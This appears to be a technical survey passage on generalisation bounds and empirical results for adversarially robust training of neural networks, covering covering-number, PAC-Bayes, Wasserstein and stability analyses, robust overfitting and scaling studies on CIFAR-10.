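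Each layer of an L-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, and passes the output to the next layer. The bounds depend on the size of each matrix, measured by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, or by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Let B be the largest Euclidean length of an input to the network.

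### A separate adversary for each path

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, make the network easier to analyse by unfolding it into a tree, with a branch for every path from the first layer to the output. They let the adversary choose a different shift on each branch, and the dual norm then gives each worst shift exactly. An adversary with this freedom can raise the loss at least as much as the real one, so the loss of the transformed network is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

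The bound can be loose even for a tiny network. Let s(x) be x for positive x and zero otherwise, and take the network 2s(x) − s(x), with correct label 1. At x = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the real adversary can lower the output from 0.5 to 0.4. In the transformed network, the first path receives 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the output falls to 0.2.

For two classes and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most one unit per unit of output, the adversarial risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

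(training loss of the transformed network) + 2A(FB + Qr)(√(2H log 2) + 1)/√n + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

H is the number of hidden layers, F bounds the Frobenius norm of the first layer, and Q bounds the dual norm of each of that layer's rows. A is the product of the later layers' bounds on the ℓ₁ norm of their rows. The radius r adds a term of order r/√n. At r = 0 the transformed network is the original one, so the bound reduces to a standard bound for unperturbed inputs.

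Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have a limited effect on generalisation. But their bound uses the training loss of a transformed network, which can stay well above the original network's worst-case training loss no matter how large the sample is. Mustafa and colleagues object that this gap grows exponentially with depth.

### Covering the perturbation set

Mustafa and colleagues work with the actual worst-case loss, using the grid argument described earlier. For networks under ℓ∞ perturbation, the main term in their bound on the gap is of order

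L(B + r√d) · S · log n · √(log(nPG + 1)) / (ρ√n).

Here S is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a factor that depends on their Frobenius norms. The loss reaches zero once the margin exceeds ρ, and P grows polynomially with n and the size of the network. G is the number of grid points in each perturbation set and is of order (rKn)^d, where K reflects how steep the loss can be.

The radius enters the bound twice. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has d = 3,072 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ radius r is 8/255, or about 0.031. If B is the length of the longest possible image, the r√d term increases the bound by only 3%. The grid increases it much more, by a factor of order √d, which is about 55.

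Any grid has at least one point, so G should be 1 at r = 0, and the argument then recovers the clean bound. The printed formula instead gives G = 0, which makes the whole term vanish and would wrongly imply that no network can overfit.

The faster rate of Mustafa and colleagues requires a loss that flattens out as it approaches zero, such as a margin loss with rounded corners. A given change in the prediction then changes the loss by at most a multiple of the square root of the loss itself, and taking the maximum over a perturbation set preserves this property. Networks with a small training loss therefore have worst-case losses that are close together, which makes them easier to cover. If T is the worst-case training loss and c is a complexity term of order 1/n, the adversarial risk is at most about

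T + 106c + √(8cT),

leaving out terms for the confidence level. The radius affects c through the same two factors as before. At T = 0 the bound is below 1 only if c is below 0.0094.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) avoid the factor from the grid in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* by bounding how far the smallest margin in a perturbation set moves when the weights change. Suppose the change moves the margin at any input x by at most a‖x‖. The smallest margin over the ball around x then moves by at most a(‖x‖ + r), since no point in the ball has norm above ‖x‖ + r. They combine this with a PAC-Bayes argument, which studies the average error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. Under ℓ₂ perturbation, the result is an existing clean bound with B + r in place of B, so r = 0 recovers it exactly.

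For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbation, the radius again adds only about 3% to this bound. If the bound has the right form, a much larger gap must come from the weights and margins that training produces. Xiao and colleagues did find that worst-case training gives networks a much larger spectral complexity, the combination of norms in their bound.

### A maximum over nearby distributions

An adversary who shifts every input also changes the distribution of the data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one has to move the observations to turn one distribution into the other. If no input moves by more than r, the new distribution is within r of the old one. Tu, Zhang and Tao, in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, therefore bound the adversarial risk by the largest ordinary risk over all distributions within distance r. By a duality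 theorem, this equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

λr + E max { loss(z′) − λ · distance(z′, Z) },

where Z is an observation and z′ ranges over the whole data space. The adversary may now move an observation anywhere, but pays a price λ per unit of distance.

Let λ⁺ be the lowest price at which the adversary gains nothing by moving any training observation. It is at most the steepest slope of the loss. For a loss between 0 and M, the adversarial risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

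(clean training loss) + λ⁺r + (24C + 12√π · ΛD)/√n + M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

C measures the complexity of the clean losses, D is the diameter of the data space, and Λ is the width of the range of multipliers λ that can be optimal for functions in the class. The term λ⁺r does not shrink with n, because the bound starts from the clean training loss. Since Λ is at most M/r, the complexity term can fall at large radii. Tu and colleagues explain this by noting that a strong adversary makes different functions perform alike.

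Lee and Raginsky had earlier bounded the same worst-case risk. According to Tu and colleagues, their first bound grows without limit as r goes to zero, and the complexity term in their second does not depend on r. Tu and colleagues say that their own bound reduces to the clean one at r = 0 because Λ vanishes. Λ does vanish for a single function, but they define it over the whole class, and flat and steep functions have different values of λ⁺, so Λ need not shrink with r. The clean bound does hold at r = 0, because any sufficiently large λ then gives the same answer and a single value works for the whole class.

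The larger set of distributions also makes the bound pessimistic. If every input is 4r from the decision boundary, an ordinary adversary, who can move each input by at most r, causes no errors, but an adversary who only has to keep the average movement within r can push almost a quarter of the inputs across.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) continues this approach and adapts Yin and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits to convolutional networks, again with 1,000 training images. The gap between training and test accuracy did not increase sharply as the networks became deeper or wider, although norm-based bounds multiply across layers. In many cases the gap levelled off as the radius grew. It was also larger for images of 196 pixels than for images of 3,136, whereas Yin and colleagues found the opposite with linear classifiers.

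### Stability of the training algorithm

All these bounds apply to every network in a class, including those that training would never produce. Stability analysis instead measures how much the trained network depends on any one observation. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) traces the main definition, uniform stability, to Bousquet and Elisseeff in 2002. Uniform stability bounds the largest change in the loss when one training observation changes, and the expected gap between true risk and training risk is at most this bound.

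For stochastic gradient descent, the proof compares two training runs whose samples differ in one observation. If the loss is smooth, a step on a shared observation multiplies the distance between the two sets of weights by at most 1 + αH, where α is the step size and H limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. The worst-case loss is not smooth, because a small change in the weights can make the worst input jump. *PRBench* (2025) therefore adds a constant to the distance at every step. If the gradient changes by at most C per unit of input, a jump across a perturbation set of radius r changes the gradient by at most 2Cr, so the added distance is at most 2αCr.

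A regression with one observation, X = Y = 1, shows the effect. At r = 0.1, the worst-case loss of a positive slope b is (|1 − b| + 0.1b)². Its derivative is −0.18 just below b = 1 and 0.22 just above. If two runs of gradient descent have slopes just below and just above 1, a step of size α on this observation leaves the slopes about 0.4α apart. Without an adversary, the derivative passes smoothly through zero at b = 1, and the slopes stay close.

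This can happen on observations that both samples share, so the added distance builds up with the number of steps and does not shrink as n grows. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) prove a bound of this kind for convex losses when several agents train together and exchange parameters. The bound grows with both the radius and the number of steps, and their experiments with logistic regression were consistent with this.

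Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, partly blames the attack used in training. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. A tiny change in the weights can flip a sign and so reverse a pixel's whole step. Tian's stability bounds depend on how strongly the attack amplifies such changes, and the sign function amplifies them strongly.

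### Robust overfitting

According to Xiao and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues showed that the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 can reach 50 percentage points. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proposed an explanation using the Gaussian model described earlier, in which robust learning needs more data than clean learning. In 2020, Rice and colleagues tracked the gap during training. In one of their runs, reproduced by Tian, the robust training error fell almost to zero while the robust test error was still 51.4%. Tian notes that when the training error is near zero in clean training, the test error is only about 4%.

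The gap can also widen as training continues. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a sharp drop in test robustness at certain points in training, for example after the first cut in the learning rate. Researchers call this robust overfitting, where the worst-case training loss keeps improving while performance on attacked test images gets worse. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists robust generalisation as a persistent challenge.

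Further training lowers the worst-case loss on the sample, as theorems about the exact worst-case minimiser require, but beyond some point it makes the network less robust on new images. A network from the middle of the run, which these theorems do not describe, can therefore be the better estimator.

The robust gap has no agreed cause. Tian took the perturbed images from successive stages of worst-case training and trained new networks on them in the ordinary way. Networks trained on images from later stages generalised less well, and this decline tracked the growth of the robust gap. Tian points out that two existing explanations conflict, since the cause is the network's fitting of training examples with a high adversarial loss in one and with a low adversarial loss in the other.

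### More data

If a shortage of data causes the gap, more data should help. *Robust Alignment* proves that in the Gaussian model, an additional number of unlabelled observations on the order of √d can close the gap between clean and robust classification. To add to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, researchers have mostly used generative models.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the test loss with

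A/Nᵃ + C/nᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and n the number of images. The term in n is an empirical convergence rate. E is a floor that neither more parameters nor more data can lower, and both C and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. One fit put the floor at 0.56 for a good image generator and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one. With rare exceptions, the networks saw each image only once in these runs, so memorised images can't explain much of the remaining loss.

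Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, classified 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record was about 71%, and a network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%. The next table adds two results listed in *VanillaBench* (2026) for networks with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features.

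| Data and network | Adversary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L with MeanSparse | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows differ partly because the ℓ∞ adversary can move an image up to 1.74 in Euclidean distance, about 3.5 times as far as the ℓ₂ adversary.

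These figures compare clean and robust accuracy on test images and do not measure the gap between training and test performance. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a robust generalisation gap of 1.72% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. A small gap does not by itself imply good robust accuracy, since a network that does equally badly on training and test images also has one.

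Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that even with unlimited data it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human performance. Part of the limit comes from the perturbation set. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and could not reliably recognise the labelled object in 727 of them. Some of these images clearly showed an object of another class. Excluding these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. Some perturbations at this radius therefore change the correct label, but the benchmark still scores the classifier against the original one, so more data will not fix these errors.

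Scaling results for text are newer and involve no norm or radius, because the adversary changes words or parts of words. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computation needed to reduce the success rate of a strong attack on spam classifiers to 10%. This computation grew as the 0.6 power of model size, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. As a share of the original training computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

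### Are the bounds numerically informative?

The norm-based bounds are too large to be informative about the error rates of deterministic networks. Xiao and colleagues report that the bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. One reason is that the bounds include the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is already 43 million for 16 layers with a norm of 3 each. At the rate n^(−1/2), reducing a bound of 10⁹ to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many training images, even if the weights stayed the same. Norm-based bounds on clean error have the same problem.

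Bounds below 1 exist for easier problems. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtains them for a risk averaged over perturbations. If 1% of the allowed perturbations of every image fool a classifier, its averaged risk may be 1%, but its adversarial risk is 100%. Xiao and colleagues also mention an informative bound for stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random.

A test set is more useful than any of the norm-based bounds. With 10,000 images not used in training or tuning, the measured error under a fixed attack is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error under that attack with 95% probability. But the error under a fixed attack can only underestimate the adversarial risk. Bartoldson and colleagues measured an accuracy about one percentage point higher under a 40-step search than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is also a compromise. *Breaking the Trade-off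 between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes its untargeted searches as fast but less effective, and its targeted ones as very effective but computationally intensive.

The search for the worst input is even cruder during training. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps per image, and even this made each training iteration take nine times as much computation as one on unmodified images. Training can be ineffective if the search is too weak. In the spam experiments, no model of any size reached the 10% target after training against random changes to the text.

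Training also does not find the exact minimum over the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network with 73.71% robust accuracy on the TRADES objective, the variant described earlier, rather than on the worst-case loss itself. They also smoothed the labels and averaged the weights over the course of training.
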